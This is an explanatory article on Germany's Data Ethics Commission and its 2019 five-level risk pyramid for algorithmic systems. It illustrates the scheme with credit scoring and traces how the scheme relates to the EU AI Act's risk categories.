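# Germany's Data Ethics Commission and its five-level risk pyramid for algorithmic systems

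## The Data Ethics Commission: mandate, members and starting points

The Data Ethics Commission (*Datenethikkommission*) was a body of 16 experts that advised the German government on data and algorithms in 2018 and 2019. It handed over its final report, the Opinion (*Gutachten*), on 23 October 2019. The 240-page Opinion contains 75 numbered recommendations. People still discuss it mainly for its proposal to sort algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm, with stricter rules at each higher level. Commentators often call the Opinion a forerunner of the European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024 that also grades its rules by risk.

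### Origin and mandate

The plan for the commission dates from the early 2018 coalition agreement between the conservative CDU and CSU and the social democratic SPD. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's web page *Data Ethics Commission* reproduces the relevant passage in English. The parties promised to set up a commission "promptly" and wanted it to produce, within one year, a framework for data policy and for dealing with algorithms, artificial intelligence and digital innovation. They wanted ethics to set limits to digitalisation, but they also hoped that answers to the ethical questions would speed up digital development and help settle social conflicts over data.

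The interior ministry and the ministry of justice and consumer protection shared responsibility for the commission. In June 2018 they presented the government's key questions on algorithm-based forecasts and decisions, AI, and data. The government appointed the 16 members on 18 July. It asked them for ethical benchmarks and guidelines that would protect the individual, preserve social cohesion, and safeguard and promote prosperity. It also asked how the state could put such guidelines into practice and supervise them, so from the start the members had an invitation to propose legislation.

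The commission's members first met in Berlin in early September 2018. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission goes to work* (2018), the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, greeted them with Pascal's line that all good principles already exist and people need only apply them. The justice minister, Katarina Barley, wanted machines that assess people to be open to review and their use to be transparent at all times.

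A year was a short time for the commission's task. In *Alle meine Daten*, a lecture he gave twelve days after the handover of the report, Ulrich Kelber (2019) estimated that the questions would provide enough work for five to ten years. Kelber was the federal data protection commissioner and had joined the commission only in January 2019. In the end, the members took about fifteen months from their appointment.

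### Members and working method

Christiane Wendehorst and Christiane Woopen led the Data Ethics Commission as co-spokespersons. Wendehorst was professor of civil law in Vienna and president of the European Law Institute. Woopen, a professor of medical ethics in Cologne, chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission.

Three of the 16 seats belonged to institutions, which could change their representatives as needed. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) sent its president, Dieter Kempf, and the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sent its executive director, Klaus Müller. The third seat belonged to the federal data protection commissioner and passed from Andrea Voßhoff to Kelber when he succeeded her. The government chose the other members as individuals. They included Marit Hansen, data protection commissioner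 of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, and Wolfgang Wahlster, who headed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and also steered work on a national roadmap for AI standards. Another member, Paul Nemitz, was a principal adviser in the justice and consumers department of the European Commission, which later proposed the AI Act.

Hansen, a member of the commission, noted in *Die Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (FIfF-Kommunikation, 2020) that lawyers outnumbered every other discipline and that only a few members had thorough training in ethics. The official list of members is consistent with this, with five professors of law and two of ethics. Hansen thought having so many lawyers suited the mandate. As a computer scientist, she also saw a difficulty, because far fewer members came from information technology and the disciplines use the same words for different things. The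 commission had little time to resolve these differences.

The members met every month for at least two days, normally behind closed doors in one of the two ministries. They did the work unpaid, alongside their jobs. They held a public conference on self-determination in the age of AI in February 2019 and a public round table in May. They also heard outside experts and exchanged views with other bodies, including the commission of inquiry on AI. In July 2019 they held a retreat of several days to argue over draft recommendations. Hansen recalled that the members agreed quickly on abstract statements but disagreed over details, and then turned to concrete scenarios.

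The commission's members disagreed much as their backgrounds would suggest. Kelber recalled some arguing for freedom of medical research and others for the protection of patient data, some promoting digitalisation in business and others defending employees. There was no recorded dissent, however, and all members adopted the recommendations by consensus, as Hansen reported in FIfF-Kommunikation. That gives the text some weight, because the president of the industry federation and the head of the consumer federation both supported it. The need for consensus may also have weakened some of the recommendations. In many of them, the commission asks the government only to "examine" or "consider" a measure, as committees often do when they agree on a problem but not fully on the remedy.

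### Algorithmic systems instead of AI

The government had asked about AI and algorithm-based decisions as two topics, but the members treated them as one. The Datenethikkommission's official summary describes AI as merely one variety of algorithmic system, which shares many ethically and legally relevant features with the others. The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Gutachten der Datenethikkommission zum Umgang mit Daten und algorithmischen Systemen* (2019) quotes the full Opinion's definition of AI as a "collective term" for technologies and applications that use digital methods on potentially very large and varied sets of data. This definition has little effect on the recommendations, which generally don't distinguish between AI and "classical" algorithms because, as Kelber explained, both raise the same ethical questions.

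Bank lending is a good test of this choice. HIIG's *Praxisbericht Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025), a report from a Berlin institute for internet research, found that systems with fixed rules still dominate lending decisions and that machine learning does not play a large part. Human experts step in when a case is complex, risky or unclear. A law that covered only learning systems would therefore miss much of the software that helps decide who gets a loan, even though being wrongly turned down is just as bad for an applicant when the decision comes from a crude rule as when it comes from a neural network.

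Some critics accused the Data Ethics Commission of placing algorithms under general suspicion. Kelber found this charge baffling and thought it obvious that the great majority of algorithms belong at the lowest level, where no special duties apply. The Opinion's own example for that level is the algorithm in a drinks machine. This answers most of the objection, but someone must still decide which level a less obvious system belongs to. Covering every sector at once also makes rules hard to write. An outside expert in the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission*, a collection of reactions to the Opinion, praised the European approach but warned that such rules might stay very abstract.

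For the Data Ethics Commission, an algorithmic system consists of the code, the rest of the technology around it, and the people and procedures involved, from the choice of training data through to use, evaluation and correction. Hansen illustrated this with a spam filter. It can be reasonable to use one even though most people do not understand how their filter sorts e-mail. The filter moves suspicious messages into a folder that the user checks now and then, so an error does little harm. If the same code deleted messages at once, it would be part of a more dangerous system.

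### The data perspective and the algorithms perspective

After merging two of the government's three topics, the members divided the whole field into a data perspective and an algorithms perspective. The recommendations follow this division, with numbers 1 to 35 covering data and numbers 36 to 75 covering algorithmic systems.

The data perspective concerns where data come from and how their use affects the people connected with them. It leads mostly to rights that one party holds against another, such as a right to have data corrected or erased. Whether the data are personal matters a great deal, because data protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies only to personal data. The algorithms perspective concerns how a system is built, how it behaves, and how it affects individuals and society, regardless of who supplied the data.

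In the case of a loan, the data perspective covers questions such as whether the bank may hold the applicant's payment history and whether she can have a mistake in it corrected. Even if the history is accurate and the bank holds it lawfully, the software may rate her too low because its designers built it on records of customers who were unlike her. She has no rights over those records, and if the bank has made them anonymous, data protection law does not cover them. The summary says more generally that a system can harm people in ethically indefensible ways even when its makers used no personal data. This was the members' main reason for wanting rules on algorithmic systems in addition to data protection. They regarded the two perspectives as separate discourses that complement each other and usually lead to separate laws, rather than as rivals or two sides of one coin.

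### Why ethics could not replace law

The members named seven principles as indispensable standards: human dignity, self-determination, privacy, security, democracy, justice and solidarity, and sustainability. They did not present these as new. In their view, digital technology had not changed the basic values of the German constitution and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, but had made it necessary to reaffirm them and weigh them again.

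People disagreed more at the time about what should follow from such principles. Companies and institutions were publishing ethical guidelines in large numbers, and the Data Ethics Commission could easily have added another set. Veronika Thiel, who searched for guidelines for the organisation AlgorithmWatch between May and October 2019, counted 109 from 95 bodies. She reported the count in the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation as Hansen's article, and judged that there was much talk and little practice.

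The Data Ethics Commission argued that ethical principles do not make regulation unnecessary. It acknowledged that ethics and law only partly overlap, since some ethical matters do not belong in a statute and some statutes have purely practical purposes. But where a technology affects fundamental rights, the central decisions belong to a legislature with a democratic mandate, which companies and expert panels lack. Law also gives citizens and businesses reason to trust that others will follow the same standards.

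The argument is strongest for cases such as credit, hiring or welfare benefits, where the person affected cannot simply refuse to take part. The members acknowledged that it leaves open how much law is enough. They warned that rigid and over-detailed statutes could slow German innovation until it fell behind the international pace. They therefore wanted legislation combined with technical standards, state-supervised self-regulation, the design of the technology itself, and education and research policy.

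### Three kinds of decision

Software can inform a decision, steer it or replace it, and the Data Ethics Commission named each case. A loan application can illustrate all three. A customer asks her bank for €20,000, and the bank's software calculates how likely she is to default from her income, debts and payment history.

Suppose first that a loan officer considers this figure alongside the customer's payslips, talks to the customer, and is free to decide either way. The decision is then *algorithm-based*, meaning that a human makes it and relies wholly or partly on information an algorithm calculated.

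Suppose instead that the bank gives the officer ten minutes per file and requires her to justify in writing any decision that departs from the software's advice. She still signs the letter, but the output shapes her decision so strongly that she has less real room for judgement. The members called such decisions *algorithm-driven*.

If the customer applies on the bank's website, and the software compares the figure with a cut-off and automatically sends a refusal, the decision is *algorithm-determined* because nobody at the bank decides on her case.

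Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so it mattered legally whether the website or the officer under pressure made the decision. A bank could hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign. The Data Ethics Commission objected that systems which only inform or steer a human decision may have almost as much influence in practice. For a customer, being refused by an officer who hardly ever contradicts the software is little different from being refused by the website. The Commission asked for additional protection against systems that inform or steer human decisions.

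The definitions lack a threshold. The code alone does not show whether a decision is algorithm-based or algorithm-driven, because the same program, used by the same officer, can produce either, depending on how the bank organises her work. The HIIG report on lending lists some of the relevant factors: how well employees understand the system, how the bank deals with errors, how employees see their own role, and how good the data are. A supervisory authority would have to examine all of these, which is much harder than checking for a human signature. A later paper on human rights, *Algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme*, still quotes all three definitions.

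The Commission's members treated the algorithm's role in a decision as one of several factors in judging how likely harm is, alongside the complexity of the decision, its effects, and whether anyone can reverse them. They did so because a larger role for the algorithm does not always mean more danger. A drinks machine releases a bottle without any human decision and harms no one, while a loan officer who follows a faulty score can cause a family to lose its house.

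## How the five-level pyramid works

The Data Ethics Commission called an algorithmic system's potential for harm its *criticality*, and wanted legal duties to increase with it. An assessor estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then assigns the system to one of five levels.

### Severity and likelihood

Severity depends partly on which rights and interests a mistaken decision would affect. The Data Ethics Commission gave privacy, life and physical integrity, and the prohibition of discrimination as examples. An assessor would also consider how badly a single person could suffer, how many people the system affects and how much total harm it could cause, and would include harm that is hard to express in money.

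Harm to society as a whole is a separate item because the members thought it could far exceed the sum of individual losses. One example is upload filters, which check posts for copyright violations before they appear online. Krafft and Zweig (2019) argued in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* that wrongly blocking a comment does its author little harm, but that error-prone filters across nearly all platforms could increasingly censor the internet as a place for open debate.

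The factors for likelihood are the algorithm's role and the decision's complexity, effects and reversibility. Effects and reversibility seem to belong under severity, but including them under likelihood makes more sense if harm means only what remains after correction. For example, a wrong refusal that the bank reverses the next day hardly hurts anyone.

Both estimates can also depend on who operates the system. Dissatisfied customers of a company with great market power have few alternatives, and people dealing with a public authority usually have none. Recommendation 68 adds a presumption that state use of algorithmic systems is sensitive, so a welfare office would probably need a good explanation for placing its software at the lowest level.

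The assessor has to look at the whole arrangement of software, data, people and procedures. Krafft and Zweig describe a case in which an assessor would have learned very little from the code alone. Airlines use software to assign seats, and in a passenger survey 35 per cent of Ryanair customers who would not pay extra sat apart from their travelling companions, compared with an average of 18 per cent. A Royal Aeronautical Society study of evacuations showed that this can be dangerous as well as annoying, because separated families move towards each other, sometimes against the escape route, and can slow down everyone else.

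### The levels and their measures

The measures at each level come on top of those at the levels below, up to the point where a ban replaces them.

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisory bodies, checks after the fact |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Possibly approval before use |
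| 4 | Serious | Stricter transparency and oversight, possibly through a live interface |
| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

At Level 1, where the drinks machine belongs, operators need only meet the general quality requirements that apply to any product. The one exception is that operators must label a machine, whatever its level, if people could confuse it with a human in an ethically problematic way. A chatbot that does no other harm could therefore be at Level 1 and still need a label.

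The wording for Level 2 varies in strength. Under Recommendation 40, regulation should follow need and "may include" a published risk assessment, among other instruments. Recommendations 45 and 49 call for mandatory labelling and a legal duty to publish a risk assessment from Level 2 upwards. The label would tell people whether, when and to what extent an algorithmic system is in use. The risk assessment would cover dangers to self-determination, privacy, bodily and personal integrity, property and equal treatment, including dangers from non-personal data. It would also have to describe the quality of the data and the model's error rates, if necessary for particular groups. Group error rates are important because a system that is wrong about one applicant in twenty overall may be wrong about one in five from a small minority.

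Licensing is first considered at Level 3. The members wrote in recommendation 41 that it "may be justified" at that level, and in recommendation 54 that licensing or preliminary checks by supervisory bodies are useful for both Level 3 and Level 4. Meyer (2019), in *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here’s What the Future May Hold*, gave systems that show people different prices based on their profiles as an example of significant harm that should sometimes require a licence. This placement is debatable under the criteria. An overcharged shopper typically loses a few euros and can go elsewhere, but a large platform can overcharge millions of people, and few of them will look for another shop if they don't know that others pay less. Krafft and Zweig put a similar case, personalised clothing adverts, in their lowest class and would consider moving it up only if tests showed that the system advertised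 overpriced goods to a particular group.

At Level 4, the operator may have to publish the factors in the calculation, their relative weights, the pool of data and the decision model. Supervisors may also get a live interface to watch the system while it runs instead of inspecting it once. Publication alone may achieve little. Krafft and Zweig recall that France released its tax calculation software in 2017, with over 17,000 variables and about 1,000 functions. The code was in a specially developed language, and outside researchers could not run it until a hackathon produced a compiler. Supervisors with a live interface would have much the same problem if they could not interpret what they saw. The Commission's members wanted a national competence centre to help with this.

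The Commission's members also wanted some people who are not individually affected by a system, mainly journalists and researchers, to have access to certain information about it. Where the State uses a Level 4 system, they suggested considering an unconditional right of access.

Meyer's example of Level 5 is killer robots. They clearly meet the criteria because the machine itself decides and nobody can reverse a death. A partial ban is more relevant to everyday software because it could forbid one use of a technology, such as personalised advertising for medical services, and permit others, such as recommending clothes. Krafft and Zweig wondered whether learning systems should be used at all in such medical advertising, where a bad suggestion could lead a vulnerable person to an untested treatment.

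### Credit scoring under the pyramid

Credit scoring is harder to classify than a drinks machine or an autonomous weapon. Assessors have to infer its level from the criteria, and two of them might well reach different answers.

Scoring applicants for a home loan can cause severe harm. Krafft and Zweig call the harm existential when a false score prevents someone who reliably repays her debts from building a house. They also see considerable harm to society, because banks will eventually stop lending if scores are too generous, and people miss economic opportunities if scores are too harsh. The stakes are much lower when an online shop uses a score to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice, so Level 2 would probably be enough there.

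Suppose one bank among many uses its own model for home loans, and its website refuses applicants automatically. A wrongly refused applicant can go to a competitor with a different model. If the competitor lends her the money, she has lost some time and perhaps a slightly better interest rate. Level 3 seems reasonable because the possible harm is significant, but other lenders will correct some of the errors.

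If almost every bank buys its scores from the same credit bureau, an applicant faces the same error wherever she applies, and there is no second model whose score could reveal it. The bureau's market power makes lasting harm more likely and more widespread. That is a good argument for placing its system at Level 4, even if its code is identical to the single bank's.

Human involvement can instead lower a system's level. If the single bank gives its loan officers enough time and authority to overrule the software, they will catch some of the errors, and Level 2 becomes defensible. Officers who have ten minutes per file and must justify every departure from the score will catch far fewer, so their bank should stay at Level 3. The level could determine whether the bank needs a licence, which would give it a reason to exaggerate its officers' freedom.

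A conscientious loan officer can ignore a bad score from the credit bureau, but other banks will still receive it. A review by someone at the bureau with the power to correct the score would help more. Krafft and Zweig make a similar point about tax returns, which some German states process automatically. The tax office has a monopoly, but a taxpayer who objects can have a human official review the case.

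### A European regulation and sectoral laws

The members wanted to put the pyramid into a new EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems (EU-ASR). Under recommendation 43, it would set general rules for every sector on which systems are permissible, how to design them, what operators must disclose, what rights affected people have, and who supervises the systems. EU and national laws would add details for each sector, also based on criticality. For example, the EU-ASR might require a risk assessment for credit scoring, while banking law would set the acceptable error rate.

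In recommendation 44, the members called for a debate on the boundary between the EU-ASR and the GDPR. They thought the new rules might need to be more flexible than data protection law.

In recommendation 52, the commission proposed loosening an existing rule by replacing the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR with graded rules and adequate safeguards for the people affected. The rules for an automatic loan refusal would then have depended less on whether a human took part and more on how much harm the refusal could do. The proposal also included additional rules for systems that only inform or steer a human decision.

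### The Krafft and Zweig matrix

The Commission modelled the pyramid on a study by Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, published in January 2019, nine months before the Opinion. They placed learning decision systems on a matrix. The horizontal axis showed the potential harm from wrong judgements to individuals and society, and the vertical axis showed how easily someone could get a second judgement from another provider or a human. They put product recommendations in the harmless top left corner and China's planned citizen score, which was to rate people's conduct and have no alternative, at the bottom right.

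From this matrix Krafft and Zweig derived five regulatory classes, numbered 0 to 4. They illustrated most of them with a single technology, the recommendation system:

- **Class 0** covers personalised clothing adverts. Operators have no standing duties, but inspectors can test a system if they suspect a problem.
- **Class 1** covers Google's search engine, as long as it personalises its results only slightly. The operator must name its learning method and quality measure, explain the system's place in the decision, and let outsiders test it by comparing inputs with outputs.
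- **Class 2** covers personalised job adverts, which might illegally exclude older people. The operator must also disclose what kinds of data it uses and enable supervisors to recalculate the system's quality.
- **Class 3** covers the targeting of election adverts. Supervisors get the training data and insight into the learning process, and the operator may use only explainable methods. Simple regressions and single decision trees qualified in 2019, while neural networks did not.
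- **Class 4** covers systems so risky that nobody should use them, unless a sufficiently large overall benefit can be proved.

The Data Ethics Commission based its criticality levels on Zweig and Krafft's work, according to Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, who cite the relevant page of the Opinion in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a white paper on the later AI Act proposal. The consumer federation vzbv, which had published Zweig and Krafft's study, also held one of the Commission's 16 seats.

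The Commission kept the five steps, from no duties to a ban, but changed much of the content. It extended the scheme to systems that do not learn, added licensing, and reserved the live interface for Level 4, whereas Krafft and Zweig wanted permanent access for testing from their second-lowest class upward. Its recommendations for Levels 3 and 4 do not restrict operators to explainable methods. The criteria of reversibility and market power reflect the second axis of the matrix.

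### Bitkom and the drinks machine

In April 2020 the digital industry association Bitkom (2020) published a 46-page response to the Opinion. It welcomed many of the recommendations on data but objected to what it saw as a judgement that algorithms are risky in themselves. Bitkom argued that Germany would not build trust in digital applications if even the algorithm in a drinks machine was considered potentially harmful. It said general regulation on this basis would lead to overregulation and useless bureaucracy, and could undermine the government's strategy to promote AI.

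The drinks machine is a poor example for this argument because it belongs at Level 1, and classifying a machine does not mean regulating it. Bitkom also complained that the Opinion neglected where and how people use algorithms, although the members had based the assessment on exactly this.

Bitkom had a better argument when it said that the Opinion paid too little attention to the benefits of AI. The criteria for criticality measure only harm. A diagnostic program that saves many patients and injures a few would get the same level as one that injures just as many and saves nobody. Legislators could still consider the benefits when they chose the measures for each level. Krafft and Zweig at least allowed a proven benefit to count in their highest class.

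Other critics feared that the rules would deter companies. Meyer reported that Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that regularly opposes heavy regulation of the technology industry, criticised the recommendations for signalling to businesses that they would adopt AI "at their own peril". Marit Hansen, a member of the Data Ethics Commission, replied that regulation also helps companies because they know which guarantees to demand from their suppliers. Her argument works best for companies that buy software, such as hospitals or carmakers, because small firms that develop it would have to pay to provide those guarantees.

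### Who classifies, and where the thresholds lie

The commission described the five levels as a useful first stage and left the legislator to develop the assessment scheme. Its own thresholds rely on adjectives, so a bank whose scoring could do "significant" harm might need a licence, while one whose scoring could do "serious" harm might also have to give supervisors a live interface. The criteria include no method for weighing a small chance of a disaster against a large chance of a minor loss. According to Meyer, AlgorithmWatch pointed out that there were thousands of existing systems and that several might fall between categories.

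Who classifies a system also matters. Operators know their systems best, but they gain from a low classification. The duty to publish a risk assessment starts only at Level 2, so an operator that wrongly chose Level 1 would publish nothing for others to check. Supervisory authorities would be more neutral but could hardly examine every program in advance. A statutory list of uses would be easier to apply but would ignore some of the context that the commission's members considered essential. A workable law would probably need to list the obvious cases and let authorities reclassify the rest.

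Krafft and Zweig proposed a workshop in which all the important parties would decide together where a system belongs. They recognised that the result depends on one's point of view, since the Chinese government would see great social benefit in its citizen score and rate the harm much lower than others would. A workshop can expose such disagreements, but a company and its customers may still not settle them.

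A correct classification can also become outdated, even if the software stays the same. Some car insurers monitor how their customers drive and set the premium accordingly. Krafft and Zweig saw no wider harm to society for the time being, because these contracts were voluntary and drivers could easily choose a conventional one. If the conventional contracts disappeared, they thought, a new assessment might even justify a ban.

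Heesen and colleagues support the concept of criticality levels but raise a more basic problem with it. Engineers can calculate the risk of a familiar machine because they know how it is built and how often its parts fail. For new AI systems such figures are often missing, and people suspect or fear many of the harms without solid evidence. Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to predict. The likelihood of harm, which is half of the definition of criticality, may therefore be little more than an informed guess.

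They also criticise the levels for greatly simplifying a complex matter, and stress that the same system can be harmless in one setting and highly critical in another. They conclude that an assessment before use is necessary but not sufficient. For the harms this assessment misses, they want monitoring during use and complaint procedures that are quick, effective and easy for ordinary people to use.

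## From the pyramid to the EU AI Act

When the Opinion appeared in October 2019, some observers expected it to influence EU rules. Meyer argued that German rules had already influenced the GDPR and that the same was likely to happen with AI. AlgorithmWatch pointed out that Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, was German and wanted to propose AI rules by March 2020. Eline Chivot, the think-tank critic, feared the same outcome and predicted that such a law would show the world how to fail in the digital economy. The European Commission's first paper mentioned the pyramid but proposed something much simpler.

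### The White Paper's two groups

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation paper on a future law, on 19 February 2020, four months after the Opinion. The White Paper's only sentence on the Data Ethics Commission describes a five-level system that leaves harmless AI alone and bans the most dangerous kinds completely. It cites this system, a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme as signs that the single market could break up if each country made its own rules. This was an odd use of the Opinion, because the Data Ethics Commission had asked for an EU regulation. The White Paper does not discuss whether five levels would be a good idea.

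The European Commission wanted only two groups, high-risk AI and the rest. An application would count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks were likely and the particular use was also risky. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. Healthcare would probably be on the list, for example, but a hospital's appointment software would not be high-risk because a fault in it rarely endangers anyone. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, would count as high-risk in any sector.

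High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, records, information for users, accuracy and human oversight. Existing law would continue to apply to all other applications, and their providers could volunteer for a quality label. The scheme had no general category of banned uses.

The European Commission did not include banking among its examples of risky sectors, so software that scores applicants for home loans might have escaped the new duties. It did mention credit in the passage on human oversight, suggesting that software could reject a credit card application as long as a human could review the decision afterwards.

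### Germany asks for more than two levels

In its response to the White Paper, Germany's federal government supported a risk-based law but thought it should have more than two risk levels. It doubted that existing law was sufficient for every application below high risk, and asked the European Commission to work with the member states on a classification graded by the size and likelihood of harm. The government said that uses that could do no harm should face no specific control.

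The government also criticised the sector condition because it would exclude dangerous uses outside the listed sectors from the start. It argued that if the European Commission already needed exceptions for recruitment and biometrics, the Commission should reconsider the definition. In its own list of relevant risks, the government included damage to democratic processes, the environment and people's participation in society. It suggested a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents, and wanted the law to include detailed rights for affected people and rules on the burden of proof.

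Much of this resembles the Opinion, which the same government had commissioned and received only months earlier. Government officials very probably drew on it. However, the passages on classification and requirements do not mention the Data Ethics Commission, and grading risks by size and likelihood is common in many fields. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) noted in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that several other contributions to the consultation proposed a similar approach.

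### The proposal of April 2021

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal dropped the two-part test. It would ban a few practices, impose extensive duties on high-risk systems, require transparency for some others and leave the rest largely alone. People usually draw this as a pyramid with four levels.

The accompanying European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) mentions the Data Ethics Commission in almost the same words as the White Paper, and again as an example of national initiatives that could fragment the market. It compares five options:

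- a voluntary label
- separate laws for particular uses
- binding rules for high-risk AI
- the same binding rules plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
- binding rules for all AI

The European Commission chose the fourth of the options, which did not include the German five-level scheme. The document cites more than 60 non-governmental organisations, the European Parliament and the EU's own expert group in support of a ban on social scoring by public authorities.

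The European Commission's digital department, which was responsible for the proposal, had ordered a study by Renda and colleagues that contains a longer account. The study describes all five levels and points out that the German scheme avoids both the White Paper's division into high and low risk and its reliance on sectors. It also compares the proposed framework with the GDPR, since both apply across sectors and emphasise individual rights and corporate accountability. The researchers completed their manuscript only in April 2021, so the final version can hardly have shaped the proposal, although officials may have seen earlier drafts.

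### Comparing the levels

The European Parliament and the member states adopted the Act in 2024 after changing many details. Its four risk categories correspond only roughly to the pyramid's five levels.

| Pyramid | AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5: complete or partial ban | Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | The Act has a closed list of bans |
| Level 4: stricter oversight, possibly a live interface | High-risk systems | The Act has no live interface |
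| Level 3: possibly approval before use | High-risk systems | Most providers assess themselves |
| Level 2: transparency duties and a published risk assessment | Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems | The Act requires no published risk assessment here |
| Level 1: no special measures | All other AI systems | Very similar |

Level 2 and the Act's transparency duties are only partly similar. Under Article 50, providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a chatbot, even if it poses little risk of harm. This duty is meant to prevent deception and can also apply to high-risk systems. It is closer to the Opinion's separate rule on labelling machines that people could mistake for humans, which applied at every level of the pyramid.

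The two schemes also classify systems differently. Under the Opinion, someone would have to assess each system in its setting. For the Act, legislators did most of this work in advance. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts or medical devices can also be high-risk. A provider can usually look up its system's category, which makes the law more predictable, but a dangerous use that nobody foresaw remains outside the high-risk category until someone amends the list.

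Article 7 still contains factors similar to the criticality criteria, which the European Commission must consider when it adds uses to Annex III. They include how autonomously a system acts, how many people it could harm, whether those people can avoid its decisions and how reversible the result is. They also include the system's benefits, which Bitkom had criticised the Opinion's criteria for omitting. The Act resembles the Opinion more closely in these factors than in the shape of the pyramid, but the European Commission uses them to decide which uses to list, not to assess each system.

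The AI Act still allows individual assessment in one exception. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it is listed in Annex III, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document this conclusion and register the system. Because providers make this assessment themselves, they have the same incentive to choose a low category as operators classifying their own systems under the pyramid, although the authorities can use the register to find these systems.

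The Data Ethics Commission had considered approval by an authority for systems at Level 3 and above. The Act instead requires a conformity assessment, a check before the system goes on the market that it meets the legal requirements. For nearly all uses in Annex III, the provider does this check itself. Biometric systems may need an outside body, and AI in products follows the procedure for that product. The legislators justified the limited role of outside bodies partly by these bodies' lack of experience with such systems. This is a reasonable argument for a transitional period, but the limited role means that an employer can buy recruitment software that no independent expert has examined.

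The Act has no counterpart to the live interface that the Data Ethics Commission considered for Level 4, which would let authorities monitor a system while it runs. High-risk systems must keep logs, and providers must monitor the systems in use and report serious incidents. Authorities can demand documents and, under certain conditions, the source code, so they can investigate a suspicion thoroughly.

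The Act also covers less software. The 2021 proposal defined AI so broadly that it included many conventional programs, but the final definition requires a system to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs. The recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by humans. The Data Ethics Commission had wanted to cover those systems too.

### Credit scoring under the Act

Annex III classifies AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or calculates their credit scores as high-risk, unless it is used to detect financial fraud. The exception for narrow procedural tasks is of little use to lenders, because it never applies to systems that profile people.

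The pyramid left open whether a single bank's model and a dominant credit bureau's model belong in the same category. Under the EU AI Act they do, and a bank cannot lower its model's category by pointing to its loan officers' discretion. But this uniform treatment may be too strict for an online shop that only decides who can pay by invoice.

The Act's definition of AI creates a larger gap. HIIG found that systems with fixed rules dominate lending, and these probably fall outside the Act if human experts wrote all the rules. In that case, the Act gives an applicant refused by a neural network more protection than one refused by a simple points table, though the GDPR may help both. It is less clear whether the Act covers scorecards with weights derived statistically from past loans.

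### Wendehorst's verdict and the final text

In 2021, Christiane Wendehorst, one of the Data Ethics Commission's two spokespersons, compared the European Commission's AI Act proposal with the Opinion in her slides *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. She acknowledged that the proposal generally reflected many of the Data Ethics Commission's points, including the structure of the regulation, the broad notion of AI, the risk-based approach and the role of sectoral and data protection authorities. Her first reaction was "largely positive".

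She warned, however, that a similar pyramid "with similar colours" should not distract from very important differences. The proposal treated sectors differently and relied on internal assessment, whereas the Opinion had favoured outside control. The proposal also paid little attention to consumer rights and the social effects of AI. Providers had to explain their systems to the businesses using them but not to the people affected, who had no individual rights and no means of private enforcement.

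Wendehorst also asked why the ban on manipulation covered only physical or psychological harm, when AI could manipulate people's economic decisions or votes too. She wondered whether a ban on social scoring should apply only to public authorities and not to powerful online platforms. She also asked why emotion recognition was missing from the high-risk list.

The final Act dealt with several of these points. It bans manipulation that causes or is likely to cause any kind of significant harm, and its ban on social scoring extends to private companies. Emotion recognition is now on the high-risk list, and employers and schools may not use it except for medical or safety reasons. But self-assessment remained the rule for most high-risk uses.

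Article 86 makes the biggest change for affected people. If a bank refuses a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, the applicant can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can also cover the algorithm-driven decisions that worried the Data Ethics Commission. It gives only a right to an explanation, and does not apply where other EU law already provides that right.

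Other provisions require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and allow anyone to complain to a supervisory authority. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. This answers part of Wendehorst's criticism of the lack of private enforcement.

Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who could be harmed, how humans will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. This resembles the Opinion's risk assessment, but most private employers are exempt. A bank must report the results to the authority but does not have to publish them.

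Mantelero (2025) considers the Act's emphasis on risk a more basic weakness. He would have preferred a law built around key principles developed specifically for AI. The Data Ethics Commission had tried to combine both approaches by setting out its ethical principles before grading risks. Mantelero also describes the implementation of the fundamental rights impact assessment as still under way.

### General-purpose models

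The Act also contains rules for general-purpose models, and these rules fit no level of the pyramid. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can draft a poem, sort job applications or advise a patient. The Opinion's approach would require a separate assessment for each use. The model alone would have no clear level because its potential for harm depends on how people use it.

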